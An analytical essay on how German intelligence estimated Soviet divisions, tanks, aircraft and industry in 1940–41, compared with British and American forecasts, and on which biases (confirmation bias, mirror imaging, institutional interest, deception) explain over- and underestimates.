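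Intercepted radio was Germany's only reliable source of intelligence before the invasion, according to *The German Campaign in Russia* (1955), a US Department of the Army study written mainly from captured German records. The listening stations stretched from Finland to Bulgaria, but they had too few staff and poor equipment, and could hear little from east of the Dnieper River. Agents in Finland and Turkey traced some troop movements. High-altitude aircraft flew over Soviet territory, but Soviet protests limited the flights and the picture remained incomplete.

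Embassies in Moscow could not supply the missing information. After meeting Stalin in July 1941, Hopkins (1941) noted in *Memorandum by Mr. Harry L. Hopkins, Personal Representative of President Roosevelt* that Stalin had told foreign embassies and military attachés nothing, except for some naval information given to the British.

German officers knew how little information they had. In January 1941 they printed about 2,000 copies of a handbook on the Soviet armed forces. It described the commander of those forces as "probably" the chairman of the Defence Committee, according to an extract in Military History Visualized's *Operation Barbarossa*.

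### Counting the divisions

The German estimate of Soviet strength grew during the planning. At the meeting of 21 July, the estimate was 50 to 75 good divisions in Europe. Two weeks later General Erich Marcks, who wrote the first full invasion plan, counted 96 infantry divisions, 23 cavalry divisions and 28 mechanised brigades available to fight Germany, a total of 147 formations. By October the General Staff's figure was about 170 divisions, with "ample reinforcements". The last estimate before the invasion was about 211 formations in European Russia, made up of 145 infantry divisions, about 25 cavalry divisions and 41 motorised or armoured brigades.

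| When | German estimate of Soviet formations in the west | Expected length of the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| July 1940 | 50–75 good divisions | 5 months |
| August 1940 | 147 | 9–17 weeks |
| October–December 1940 | About 170, plus reinforcements | 8–10 weeks |
| June 1941 | About 211 | 11–14 weeks, with a 3-week pause for supplies |

The estimates rose after August partly because they included the troops guarding other borders, whom Marcks had left out. Even so, the planners came to expect a considerably larger opponent but not a longer war. They did not enlarge their own force either. Marcks had planned to use 147 German divisions, and in December Halder proposed 137.

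Historians disagree about how accurate the final count was. Megargee, in *Rejecting Catastrophe*, writes that the Germans overestimated the number of Red Army units in the western military districts by 30 to 50 per cent. Others think the figure of about 200 divisions, which Halder later gave as the German starting point, was nearly right. Both claims can be true if they cover different areas. According to WW2 Clash, a website on the war, the Soviet force in the west had 220 divisions, with 163 in three defensive belts and 57 in reserve behind them.

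| German figure | Formations | Against the 163 in the belts | Against all 220 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western border regions, June 1941 | 178 | 9% too high | 19% too low |
| Halder's "about 200" | 200 | 23% too high | 9% too low |
| All European Russia, June 1941 | 211 | 29% too high | 4% too low |

In the bottom row, the same German count can look almost exact or nearly a third too high, depending on which Soviet divisions it is compared with. Comparing the German total for European Russia with only the forward divisions gives the lower end of Megargee's range. His upper figure of 50 per cent must come from some other comparison.

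The German count was less accurate for the Soviet Union as a whole. By Megargee's figures, the Red Army had 401 divisions on 1 August after forming 144 and losing 46, so it must have started with 303. The Germans had listed about 249 formations, 18 per cent fewer, even counting every brigade as a division.

German intelligence also overestimated the share of the Red Army within reach. Its final table placed 71 per cent of Soviet formations in the western border regions, but the 163 divisions in the forward belts were only 54 per cent of the true total. A German general relying on the table would therefore have overestimated how much of the Red Army he could eliminate by destroying the forward armies.

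Megargee says the Germans believed the Red Army had 2 million men, when it had over 5 million, but the lower figure probably describes the peacetime army. Spread over 249 formations, 2 million men would be about 8,000 each, including everyone in headquarters, supply and training, which is far too few for an army at war strength. In a 1987 article on Foreign Armies East, the historian David Thomas analysed a document from January 1941 that implies a Soviet strength of 6.2 million. If he read it correctly, German intelligence overestimated the size of the wartime army.

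### The divisions that did not yet exist

According to Military History Visualized, German planners assumed that the Soviet Union had enough men for another 50 divisions but could not equip them properly, so they planned against a total of 150. The stated aim at Hitler's conference of 5 December 1940 was to destroy the Russian army and prevent its "regeneration", according to a record published by the Nuremberg Trials Project. German troops were to advance until the Luftwaffe could bomb the regions where Soviet war industry remained.

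By 1 July the Soviet Union had called up 5.3 million more men. The 50 extra divisions that the Germans allowed for would have needed only 750,000, assuming 15,000 men per division. Many of the recruits filled gaps in existing units, but the country had many more men to draw on. *Hitler's Soviet delusion*, a collection of quotations on the war, cites the historians David Glantz and Jonathan House for a figure of 14 million trained reservists.

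In early July the German command thought the war was almost over. Halder wrote on 3 July that it was probably no exaggeration to say that Germany had won the campaign within 14 days. On 8 July he and the army's commander-in-chief, Walther von Brauchitsch, reported to Hitler that they had identified 164 Soviet rifle divisions. They believed 89 had been destroyed, 46 were still fit for battle and 18 were in secondary theatres. They did not know where the other 11 were.

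The figure of 89 was far too high by Soviet reckoning, which put the Red Army's losses at only 46 divisions of all kinds more than three weeks later. The Germans probably counted any division they had broken up in battle, while the Soviet command kept many of these on its list and refilled them. German airmen had made a similar mistake over Britain, claiming about three aircraft for each one they shot down.

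By 11 August Halder's tone had changed. He wrote that the Germans had underestimated the "Russian colossus" and that they had expected about 200 enemy divisions but had already counted 360. He added that the new divisions were poorly armed and often badly led, but "if we smash a dozen of them, the Russians simply put up another dozen".

By 1 August some 447 Soviet divisions had existed at one time or another, the original 303 and 144 new ones, so Halder's figure of 360 was not an exaggeration. If his total was cumulative, as it seems to have been, his intelligence officers had identified about four-fifths of them.

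A simple calculation shows why a fair opening count had led to such a poor forecast:

divisions left = opening divisions + (new divisions a day − divisions lost a day) × days

The Germans thought they had destroyed 89 divisions in 16 days, or 5.6 a day. Soviet figures for the first 40 days give 1.15 divisions lost and 3.6 formed a day. The table starts with the German assumptions, without the 50 extra divisions that the planners thought the Soviet Union could not properly equip, and then corrects those assumptions.

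| What is corrected | Opening divisions | Lost a day | New a day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 5.6 | 0 | None left by 28 July |
| Opening count | 220 | 5.6 | 0 | None left by 1 August |
| New divisions | 200 | 5.6 | 3.6 | None left by early October |
| Losses | 200 | 1.15 | 0 | None left by mid-December |
| Losses and new divisions | 200 | 1.15 | 3.6 | 298 on 1 August, and rising |

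Correcting the opening count would have delayed the forecast of victory by four days. Correcting either the losses or the new divisions would have delayed it by months, but the projected army grows only if both are corrected. The example overstates how easily the Soviets recovered, because it treats new divisions as equal to old ones and has every new division reach the front at once. Even weaker new divisions would explain Halder's surprise, since by 1 August the Red Army had formed 144 of them, almost three times the 50 that German planners had thought it could man but not properly equip.

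WW2 Clash's *Paulus Develops Marcks Plan* counts 229 Soviet divisions destroyed by 31 December 1941, more than the 202 that Kinzel had thought the Red Army possessed. If his estimate had been right and the Soviet Union had been unable to raise new divisions, it would have had none left.

Sources disagree about how many divisions the Red Army raised in 1941. Weapons and Warfare gives 194 new divisions and 84 brigades. The division figure looks too low, because Megargee puts Soviet forces in the west at 343 divisions in late November. To have that many after losing 229, the Red Army would have needed roughly 270 new divisions. Military History Visualized cites Glantz for more than 800 "division equivalents" and calls this over 16 times what the Germans assumed. But this total counts combined brigades as divisions and probably includes units that existed before the invasion, so it exaggerates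 the German error.

Soviet planners had expected losses on this scale. According to WW2 Clash's *The Russian Defensive Plan*, they assumed from the experience of the First World War that they would lose and have to replace their entire deployed force every four to eight months. They began with 220 divisions in the west and lost 229 in just over six months, so their assumption was about right.

In May 1941 Halder expected the German army to suffer 275,000 casualties in the opening battles and another 200,000 in September, according to Weapons and Warfare. The replacement pool held 385,000 men. By his forecast, Germany would run short of trained replacements during September, which would matter little if the Red Army had collapsed by then. German losses had reached nearly 700,000 by mid-November.

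Halder's diary needs care as evidence. Megargee warns that Halder edited it heavily after the war, and the Department of the Army's study also draws on papers he wrote for the Americans. Davie, in *What were the main reasons for the German defeat in the East?*, notes that the German generals in that American programme tried to shift the blame for their defeat. Halder might have wanted to appear more realistic than he had been. But the numbers in his August entry agree well with Soviet ones, and he left in the embarrassing July entry.

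Halder did not act on his doubts for long. Colonel Walter Warlimont of the armed forces high command had concluded by 6 August that Germany would not reach its goals in 1941. Halder disagreed, and on 23 November he told his staff that Russia's military power was no longer a danger to Europe. German intelligence thought the Soviet forces were too exhausted to attack, but in early December they attacked outside Moscow, using reserves that the Soviet command had ordered forward on 24 November. The German staff had corrected its count of Soviet divisions in August but still assumed that few existed beyond those it knew of.

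### Tanks, aircraft and factories

Hitler said on 4 July that Germany had destroyed the Soviet tank and air forces and that the Russians could not replace them. The claim of destruction was easy to believe. German troops took 2,500 tanks in an encirclement near Minsk and another 2,000 near Smolensk by the middle of the month, a third more in total than the 3,350 Germany had assembled for the whole invasion.

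*Hitler's Soviet delusion* repeats a story that Hitler said he might not have started the war had he known how accurate the prewar figures for Soviet tanks from Heinz Guderian, one of Germany's leading tank generals, were. The remark is only hearsay, but if it is true, Germany had a good estimate of Soviet tank numbers and Hitler did not believe it.

The Germans also misjudged how the Red Army organised its armour. Their June table listed 46 motorised and armoured brigades. Stalin told Hopkins on 31 July that he had 60 tank divisions, each with 350 to 400 tanks. The Red Army had recently expanded many of its brigades into divisions, and Foreign Armies East seems to have missed the change. An officer could therefore identify most of the armoured units correctly and still expect far fewer tanks than they had. British officers had made a similar error when they identified the right German squadrons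 but assigned them the wrong number of aircraft.

Stalin's own figures are unreliable. He claimed to have 24,000 tanks, including about 4,000 heavy tanks and 8,000 medium ones of just over 30 tons. He said that Soviet factories made 1,000 tanks a month, half of them medium or heavy. At 500 a month, 12,000 medium and heavy tanks would have taken two years to build, even with no losses, but the new medium tank had gone into production only in 1940. Stalin was asking for American steel and tanks and may have wanted his army to look worth supplying. Hopkins recorded that no other source had confirmed anything Stalin told him.

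The tanks were real. The 30-ton tank was the T-34, which had armour 45 millimetres thick, and the heavy tanks of 48 and 52 tons match the two versions of the KV, which had 75 millimetres of armour. Weapons and Warfare says that German intelligence knew nothing about the T-34 and that German anti-tank shells bounced off it. General Günther Blumentritt later described the effect on German soldiers as "tank terror". Like the American error about the Zero, this error concerned quality, so counting divisions could not have revealed it.

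German estimates of the Soviet air force were more detailed but not obviously more accurate. In June 1941 the Germans expected 8,000 aircraft, 6,000 of them in Europe. These included 2,000 fighters, of which only 250 to 300 were modern. On 12 July the German high command announced that it had destroyed 6,233 Soviet aircraft, more than the Germans had expected to find in Europe. The estimate was too low or the claim was too high, and probably both. The Soviets admitted losing only 1,900 aircraft in their communiqués. The Department of the Army notes that the Luftwaffe won control of the air even though the Soviet air force was surprisingly large.

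Estimates of Soviet industry mattered most if the war was long. Marcks wrote in August 1940 that the industrial areas of Asiatic Russia were not greatly developed, and he expected Soviet resistance to disintegrate once Germany held Moscow. Ernst Köstring, the German military attaché in Moscow, disagreed when Marcks showed him the plan. He said that the Soviet Union had vast industrial resources beyond the Urals and that the Russians could improvise well enough to reorganise their transport without Moscow. The planners kept to Marcks's view of industry, even though he had formed it in Berlin.

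In November 1940 Göring asked General Georg Thomas, who ran the armed forces' economic office, what Germany would gain from invading the Soviet Union. Thomas reported that occupying European Russia up to the Urals would give Germany 75 per cent of the country's armaments capacity and almost all of its precision-tool and optical industries.

Stalin gave Hopkins nearly the same figure, saying that about 75 per cent of his munitions plants were in the areas around Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev. Hopkins inferred that a German advance 150 miles beyond those cities would destroy almost three-quarters of Soviet industrial capacity. Thomas had apparently located the factories well. But Stalin added that he had already dispersed many of the larger plants and was moving machine tools eastward, so researchers could not tell from the 1940 locations where the factories would be working in 1942.

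Hitler's invasion order of December 1940 stated that once German troops reached the Volga, the Luftwaffe could, if necessary, neutralise the last industrial region left in Russian hands, the Urals. The plan therefore depended on reaching the Volga before the Soviet Union could rebuild in the east.

In the spring of 1941, Soviet officials let a few Luftwaffe experts visit aircraft factories in the Urals, which gave the Germans a chance to check part of the estimate. The experts saw six plants and reported that the Soviet Union had begun a large aircraft production programme. According to the Department of the Army, nobody heeded this report or any other warning.

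The Soviet hosts may have wanted to deter an attack, much as the Germans had wanted to frighten General Vuillemin in 1938. The Luftwaffe's experts seem to have reported accurately what they saw, but their superiors had already decided to invade. Rivalry among German agencies may also have kept the report from the army's planners, though there is no direct evidence of this.

### Secrecy, the purges and contempt

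Soviet secrecy plausibly explains which German estimates were wrong. German radio stations could pick up signals from the border districts, where the count was good, but not from the interior, where the reservists, new tanks and eastern factories were. Secrecy does not explain why the planners treated what they could not see as if it hardly existed. Britain's Air Staff had filled gaps in its knowledge of the Luftwaffe with worst-case assumptions, whereas the German army assumed that the Soviet Union had few reserves and little equipment, and that its government would fall.

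In December 1940 General Friedrich Paulus, Halder's deputy, ran a map exercise simulating the campaign. It showed that German forces would hardly be strong enough to spread across the widening Soviet theatre if the Red Army could keep resisting. Paulus reported this to Halder, but a week later a conference of senior staff officers concluded that the campaign would take no more than eight to ten weeks. Most of those present did not expect the Red Army to last long enough for this weakness in the plan to matter.

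The Germans had some evidence that the Red Army was weak. In the purges of the late 1930s, Stalin had dismissed, imprisoned or killed tens of thousands of officers. The Red Army then performed badly against Finland, a much smaller country, in the winter of 1939–40. Most German staff officers formed a low opinion of it from that war, although Soviet commanders learned from their mistakes and won that war.

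German intelligence also knew that the Red Army was reforming. According to a history quoted in the online discussion *Quantitative research on demographic measurables and combat effectiveness?*, German officers noted its stricter discipline and more realistic manoeuvres, and saw that the Soviet government had withdrawn the political commissars it had reintroduced in 1937. They thought the Red Army was making a huge effort to become a first-rate modern force, and in January 1941 they set out these views in a leaflet on Russian methods of war.

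The low opinion of Soviet commanders was partly correct for the summer of 1941. The Germans achieved complete tactical surprise, and the Soviets lost some 20 divisions in the encirclement near Minsk. The purges and the Finnish war were evidence of how well Soviet officers led their troops. But the German forecast also depended on how many reservists the country could call up and how many tanks its factories could build, and neither the purges nor the Finnish war provided much evidence about that.

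Contempt for the Soviet people and state made it easier to ignore the difference. According to Megargee, most German generals saw the Soviet Union as a mob of inferior Slavs under Jewish leadership, which would collapse after one good blow. Hitler told them that they had only to kick in the door and the whole rotten structure would come down. Megargee thinks racism is the only apparent explanation for why these officers, who served a dictatorship themselves, expected another dictatorship to fall apart after its first defeat.

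The planners also had a political argument. They believed that people in the territories the Soviet Union had recently annexed, and many in Ukraine and the Caucasus, were hostile to it. This belief had some basis, since some communities welcomed the Germans as liberators. But the German forces had orders to wage a war of extermination. They murdered Jews and Communists, starved prisoners and took food from civilians, and millions of Soviet citizens were dead by the spring of 1942. Germany's conduct reduced whatever chance there had been of a Soviet political collapse.

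Victory over France was probably the main reason Germany's low opinion of the Red Army became a plan of attack with set dates. The Germans had taken only weeks to beat what they considered the strongest army on the Continent. Thomas, the historian of Foreign Armies East, argues that this convinced the high command that defeating the Soviet Union was essentially a matter of preparing the operation correctly. He finds that the section's reports did nothing to correct this view. The speed of France's defeat was a poor guide to how long the Soviet Union could fight, because France had far less room to retreat and could not form a second army behind the first.

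Thomas calls the performance of Kinzel's section before the invasion plainly poor. That seems too harsh on its count of divisions but fair on its judgement of what the Soviet Union could do next. Most of the army's leadership shared the blame for that misjudgement, because they had set the length of the campaign even though Kinzel's officers had not shown that the Soviet Union lacked reserves.

### Forecasts in Washington and London

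American and British leaders also expected the Soviet Union to lose, though they did not share Nazi racial doctrine, so that doctrine may not fully explain Germany's low estimates of Soviet strength. On 21 June 1941, the evening before the invasion, Churchill said at dinner that Russia "will assuredly be defeated", according to his private secretary's diary (quoted in Lytton 2012).

Brigadier General Sherman Miles, the acting head of US Army intelligence, was only slightly more hopeful three weeks later. In *Strategic Estimate of the Situation* (1941), he called the Soviet Union badly organised but formidable because of its size. At most, he expected it to survive in "distant fastnesses" once the German attack was exhausted. That July, according to Weapons and Warfare, the American General Staff told journalists in confidence that the Soviet Union could collapse within weeks.

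On 18 July Miles signed a gloomier American intelligence forecast, the War Department's *Strategical Estimate of the Situation* (1941). It envisaged that by July 1942 Germany would have defeated the Soviet Union and occupied it as far as Lake Baikal, and possibly to the Pacific. Hitler intended to stop at a line from the Volga to Archangel, some 2,000 miles west of Lake Baikal.

The Americans underrated the Soviet forces and also overrated the German ones. Miles estimated that the Luftwaffe had about 11,000 aircraft in 850 squadrons, or about 13 per squadron, although the British had lowered their own estimate to nine per squadron in April. He thought that about 5,000 aircraft were fighting in the east. A table compiled by the Department of the Army after the war puts the actual number at 2,000. An observer who overestimated German air strength in the campaign by this much could expect a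 Soviet defeat even without a low opinion of the Red Army.

These forecasts show that someone without Nazi beliefs could reach the German conclusion from the purges, the Finnish war and the fall of France, but prejudice may still have played a part in them. Britain's Chiefs of Staff had been hostile to the Soviet Union and doubtful about its army since at least early 1939, before the Finnish war. Many Western observers also thought the Soviet economy was too badly run to support a long war, and underestimated how many men and weapons the country could supply. Dislike of communism could have led officers in London, Washington and Berlin to the same mistake.

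Miles wrote after three weeks of German victories, when even Halder thought the campaign was won, whereas Kinzel and Marcks made their estimates in peacetime, with months to look for contrary evidence and an attaché in Moscow who offered some. Nazi ideology therefore does less to explain why the Germans first expected a quick victory than why they planned for nothing else, and why Halder still dismissed Soviet power in November after counting 360 divisions in August.

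Stalin's own forecast was too optimistic. He told Hopkins that the winter front would run west of Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev, probably no more than 100 kilometres from where it was then. In September the Germans encircled Kiev and captured over 600,000 soldiers.

Churchill and Roosevelt did not rely much on either forecast. Churchill expected a Soviet defeat but said the same evening that he would "go all out to help Russia". Hopkins promised Stalin whatever supplies were ready, but advised Roosevelt not to hold a conference on long-term aid before 1 October, because he thought they would know by then whether there was still a front to supply.

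## Which biases explain which errors

Officers in Berlin, London and Washington all underrated the Soviet Union in 1941, but Nazi doctrine could have misled only those in Berlin. A cause that looks obvious in one case may be missing from another with the same error, so each explanation needs testing against all the cases. The table includes one success, the American view of Japanese industry.

| Estimate | Error | Evidence | Prior belief | Estimator's interest | Deception by the rival |
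|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British forecast of the German first line, 1934 | Too low: 1,440 for 1942, against 2,999 in 1938 | Scattered secret reports | Germany would expand soundly | Orderly growth for the RAF | Secret rearmament |
| British count of the German first line, June 1940 | About 30% too high | Good on units, poor on their size | Germany wanted a knock-out blow | Preparing for the worst | Pre-war boasts, mostly discounted |
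| German count of British fighters, July 1940 | About 30% too high | Good on squadrons, poor on output | The Luftwaffe was superior | An attack about to start; pleasing Göring | None known |
| German count of British fighters, September 1940 | Half the true figure or less | Airmen's inflated claims | The RAF was nearly finished | An attack under way | None known |
| American and British view of Japanese aircraft, 1937–41 | Too low | Little, and often ignored | Japan could only copy | None clear | Closed bases, evasive hosts |
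| American view of Japanese torpedoes, to 1943 | Too low: true range over three times that of America's own | Rare reports | Japan could only copy | Defending America's own torpedo | Direct lies |
| German count of Soviet formations in the west, June 1941 | 4% too low, or 29% too high against forward units only | Radio near the border | The Red Army was weak | An attack already planned | Secrecy |
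| German allowance for new Soviet divisions, 1941 | Too low: 50, against 144 by 1 August | Almost none | The Soviet state would collapse | An attack already planned | Secrecy, but a factory tour in 1941 |
| American view of Japanese industry | Broadly right | Public budgets, trade figures | Japan depended on imports | None clear | Little |

Three of the four counts of existing forces were within about a third of the actual figure, but forecasts of growth and judgements of weapons could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

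The historian Ernest May drew a related distinction, between capabilities and intentions, in *Knowing One's Enemies* (1984), a collection on how governments assessed their rivals before the two world wars. According to a Reviews in History review of *The Image of the Enemy*, a later book modelled on May's, his rule was that intelligence agencies usually understand a rival's capabilities better than its intentions. But the political scientist Robert Jervis reports in *War and Misperception* (1988) that May found the reverse for the years before 1914. By Jervis's account, governments before the Second World War misjudged capabilities less badly than in 1914, and intentions worse. May's rule therefore fits the 1930s, but mainly for forces a rival already had, since the British in 1934 and the Germans in 1941 misjudged forces that did not yet exist.

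### Secrecy and the direction of error

Secrecy did not always push estimates in the same direction. Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all hid much of their strength, but the British overestimated the Luftwaffe in 1940, while the Americans underestimated Japanese weapons and the Germans underestimated Soviet reserves. Even estimates of a single rival could err in both directions. According to Rasor's summary of May's collection, the British underestimated German forces but exaggerated the German air threat. Jervis adds that they thought Germany's economy was more vulnerable than it was, partly because they believed it was already fully stretched when war began.

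Secrecy widens the range of figures an officer can reasonably believe. A radio operator who identified a Staffel by its call sign could not tell whether it had 7 or 12 aircraft, so whoever wrote the estimate had to choose a figure.

Twenty years before his article on war, Jervis (1968) proposed in *Hypotheses on Misperception* that people make such choices through what amounts to confirmation bias. He thought this bias is stronger when the evidence is ambiguous and when people are confident in their beliefs. Jervis was writing about intentions, but evidence about what a closed hangar contains is ambiguous too. On this view, secrecy gives an officer's beliefs more influence over the estimate, and those beliefs determine whether it is high or low.

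The American record on Japan fits this account. According to Pyke (2017), the belief that Japan copied others was present throughout the interwar years, but it distorted American estimates most from 1937, when observers had almost no information.

Jervis cites an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people cards with the suit colours reversed, such as red spades. People needed a longer look to identify these cards, and some mistook them for normal ones. American observers similarly mistook a Japanese bomber for a German Junkers or Heinkel. According to the Government of Canada's account, German airmen who did not expect an effective British control system attributed the RAF's success in finding them to luck.

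In the experiment, people who had recognised one odd card identified the next much faster. American officers did not learn as quickly from the wrecked A5M, the first Japanese fighter they recognised as largely Japanese. This may be because the next aircraft often went to a different officer, who had no memory of the A5M report.

### Respect, contempt and precedent

Prior respect or contempt for a rival seems to explain whether estimates were too high or too low. The British feared German air power and overestimated it. Many Americans looked down on Japanese designers, German generals looked down on the Soviet state, and both groups underestimated their rivals.

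The British forecast of 1934 is the hardest case for this explanation. The Air Staff expected the German air force to grow slowly because they respected German planners, so their respect made the forecast too low. Schmid's count of July 1940 is also hard to explain this way, since he thought the RAF inferior but overestimated its number of fighters.

Some of what looks like contempt may have been a poor choice of precedent. Classics of Strategy's *On Strategic Thinking* argues that Hitler knew about Napoleon's failure in Russia in 1812 but hoped to repeat 1917, when German victories helped drive Russia out of the First World War. But Stalin had crushed his opponents, while the Russian government of 1917 had weak leaders and strong internal enemies. Jervis suggests that people favour analogies with recent events that they took part in and that mattered greatly to their country. The victories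 of 1917 and 1940 met all these conditions for a German general in 1941, while 1812 met none.

A recent surprise can also push the next estimate in the opposite direction. The Reviews in History article describes Mark Stout's research on how American officials treated jihadist terrorism as a minor threat before the attacks of September 2001 and overestimated it afterwards. British estimates of Germany also swung upward after the low forecasts of 1934. But Halder admitted in August 1941 that he had underestimated the Soviet Union, and by November he was underestimating it again.

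### Assuming the rival is like oneself

An officer who assumes a rival will do what his own side would (mirror imaging) will underestimate the rival if it is doing more than that and overestimate it if it is doing less.

Mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will make the choices you would, explains errors about weapons well. American engineers had abandoned oxygen torpedoes and would not have built a fighter as light as the Zero, so they underrated both. Mirror-imaging also explains opposite errors about the same rival. The British Air Staff assumed that Germany would expand its air force at a sensible pace, but Göring expanded it faster, so the 1934 forecast was too low. The Air Staff also assumed that Germany would keep large reserves, so the British estimate of German reserves in 1940 was far too high.

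Analysts made a similar error in the Cold War to the one about the reserves. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) describes American predictions that the Soviet Union would raise its missile production to 500 a year. Analysts had extrapolated from what the American economy could do. The Soviet economy was much weaker, and in the early 1960s Soviet leaders thought about 200 intercontinental missiles would be enough to deter an attack.

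Mirror imaging explains whether estimates were too high or too low in more cases than any other explanation here, but it fails for the German view of the Soviet Union. German generals erred by assuming that the Soviet dictatorship would be far more fragile than their own.

### Purpose, interest and deception

A staff preparing a defence has reason to guess high about a rival's strength, and one preparing an attack may guess low because a high figure would threaten its plan. This fits Britain in 1940 and Germany in 1941, but not the Pacific, where the Americans and British were the defenders and still guessed low.

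Jervis thinks people are most alert to a grave danger when they believe they can do something about it. This may explain the British errors, since Britain could build more fighters at home but had few aircraft to spare for Singapore. It explains the American error less well, because the US Navy could easily have changed its night tactics.

Wishful thinking may also explain attackers' low estimates. Jervis doubts that it explains much, and argues that when people's expectations and desires conflict, they usually believe what they expect. The British estimate of June 1940 supports him, because the officers who made it wanted Germany to have few bombers but believed it had a great many. The German planners of 1941 both wanted and expected a weak Red Army, so their case doesn't show which of the two shaped their estimate.

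If armed services exaggerate threats to get money, the British Air Staff should have produced the highest forecasts of German strength in 1934 and 1935. Instead, it predicted slow German growth and resisted a faster British programme. An interest in orderly expansion could account for this, but an interest defined that loosely could explain almost any estimate. The American Bureau of Ordnance is a better example of bias from institutional interest, since a superior Japanese torpedo would have reflected badly on the one it had designed.

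Independent agencies can have such interests too. Allen Dulles, a former head of the CIA, claimed that his agency could be objective because it was not committed to any particular military hardware. Jervis replied that the CIA had its own reason to prefer a worldview in which espionage mattered.

An officer's training can also bias an estimate, even when the officer isn't seeking an advantage. Jervis describes an experiment in which business executives from sales, accounting and production read the same case and recommended what would be best for the whole company. Their recommendations heavily reflected their own departments.

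British air intelligence behaved similarly. Cox records that on 15 May 1940 Elmhirst wrote that the first object of the German offensive in the west, then under way, was to seize air bases for attacking England. On 3 June the head of air intelligence endorsed a proposal to send more fighters to France, about two weeks after the War Cabinet had decided to send no more. Officers who saw the whole campaign as preparation for an air attack on Britain would also easily believe the figure of 2,500 bombers.

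Deception explains the torpedo error well, because Japanese officers lied about the weapon and the Americans believed them. But the German command still guessed low after the Soviet Union showed German experts its aircraft factories in the Urals. Fear of deception can also cause errors. *The Image of the Enemy* (Manosevitz, 2016), a review of the same book on intelligence since 1945, recounts how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected accurate intelligence about American and NATO plans in 1961. He had authorised planting false information in the West and assumed that the West was doing the same to him. The American attaché made a milder version of this mistake in 1923, when a Japanese specialist told him the truth about spare torpedoes and he suspected a "clever ruse".

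The error in the German tally of September 1940 did not require any of these beliefs or interests. British airmen exaggerated their victories too, although their side's beliefs and interests were quite different.

### What each kind of error costs

A deliberately high estimate can be reasonable. Jervis points out that decision-makers have to weigh the cost of an error as well as its likelihood. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a rival has 1,000 bombers and a 30 per cent chance that it has 2,000. Preparing for 2,000 when there are only 1,000 would waste £10 million, while preparing for 1,000 when there are 2,000 would result in £60 million of damage.

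| Policy | Cost if the rival has 1,000 (70%) | Cost if the rival has 2,000 (30%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for 1,000 | £0 | £60 million | £18 million |
| Prepare for 2,000 | £10 million | £0 | £7 million |
| Prepare for 2,000, and provoke an arms race if the rival had 1,000 | £30 million | £0 | £21 million |

In the first two rows, the minister should prepare for the larger force, although it probably does not exist. This holds whenever the chance of 2,000 bombers is above one in seven. Richard Perle, an American defence official, made a similar argument about the Soviet Union in the 1970s, saying that an unnecessary build-up would only waste money. Jervis objects that governments rarely notice how threatening their own precautions look to others. The third row includes the harm from appearing threatening, which makes preparing for the larger force the worse choice unless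 the chance of 2,000 bombers exceeds one in three.

The minister can make this calculation only if the estimate includes the odds. An intelligence officer who reports 2,000 to be safe has already made the decision for the minister, who may unknowingly add a second margin. The figure of 4,800 tons of bombs a day reached its readers this way, without the conditions it depended on.

The harm these errors did depended on how governments acted on them. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, describes several ways misjudgements can lead to war, including military overconfidence, failed appeasement and failure to prepare. Germany was overconfident in 1941, and Britain and the United States failed to prepare in the Pacific. At Munich, overestimates of German bombers strengthened the case for giving way.

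The main danger of Britain's 1940 overestimate was political. Jervis notes that while France was falling, the Cabinet spent two days debating whether to open talks with Germany.

The unequal consequences of overestimating and underestimating an enemy are more useful as advice to analysts than as an explanation of their errors. An attacker who overrates the enemy may miss an opportunity, but one who underrates it may start a war that he cannot win. The German planners of 1941 underestimated their enemy even though this risk gave them a stronger reason than the British to overestimate it.

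### What corrected the errors

The British estimate of German bombing improved in July 1940 because Lindemann, an outsider, asked questions that exposed the assumptions behind it just as new Enigma decrypts supplied better ones. The director of intelligence called the decrypts "apparently sure evidence". The later Singleton inquiry also brought in an outsider.

New evidence alone often failed to correct an estimate. Washington rejected a correct report of the *Mogami* class's new guns, and the German command ignored the evidence from the visit to the Urals. Jervis suggests that contrary facts are easier to explain away when they arrive one at a time than when many arrive at once. Reports of the 24-inch torpedo came singly over several years, whereas the decrypts of 1940 came in quantity and in the Luftwaffe's own words.

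Jervis also recommends appointing devil's advocates, preferably people who believe the unpopular view. He suggests that the attack on Pearl Harbor might have surprised the American government less if someone had been assigned to argue that Japan would attack there. He accepts that this takes up staff and causes quarrels. Felmy and Köstring were genuine dissenters in Germany, but they changed nothing. Lindemann was no better informed about the Luftwaffe than Felmy, but he had the prime minister's confidence.

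American analysts tried another method in the winter of 1941–42. CIA's *The Eastern Front at the Turning Point* describes how a new intelligence office, the Coordinator of Information, used tonnages and train numbers to estimate whether German armies in Russia could get enough supplies for another offensive. Its researchers had so little information that they relied partly on the *New York Times* to reconstruct the campaign division by division.

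First they worked out how many days each type of division had spent in each type of fighting, and multiplied the days by the supplies it would use per day. By their estimate, an infantry division in heavy fighting needed 1,364 tons a day, 84 per cent of it ammunition. They then calculated that the captured railways could, at their peak, bring 275 supply trains a day to the main bases. Each train carried 480 tons, a fifth of it for the railways themselves, which left 105,600 tons a day for the armies.

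The researchers concluded that German supplies had been sufficient overall, with temporary and local shortages, and that the Germans used quiet periods at the front to build up stocks. Both conclusions were right, but Halder's diary and other German sources show that the figures were far off.

| | American estimate | German figure | Estimate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisions at the start | 195 | 141 | 1.4 |
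| Tanks in an armoured division | 430 | 210 | 2.0 |
| Supply trains a day | 275 | 59, in September | 4.7 |
| Tons of ammunition a day in August | 66,082 | About 8,200 | 8 |

The conclusion still held because it depended on comparing needs with deliveries, and the researchers had overestimated both. According to the CIA article, the largest error in the estimate of needs probably came from assuming that German divisions stayed at full strength, when they had fallen to about half their original fighting power. The researchers had also adapted the US Army's rates of ammunition use to German guns, so mirror imaging could affect even a numerical calculation.

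The method's advantage was that others could correct one factor without reopening the whole argument. When analysts later checked whether the German economy could support such consumption, they cut the ammunition estimate by about 60 per cent within a few months. The same cut to the August figure would still have left it about three times too high. But Paulus's map exercise of December 1940 had shown that even a sound calculation might have no effect.

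### Few cases, mostly failures

Nine estimates are too few to tell half a dozen explanations apart, especially when some of the estimates came from the same staffs. Whether an estimate was too high or too low can also depend on what it is compared with, as it does for the German count of Soviet divisions.

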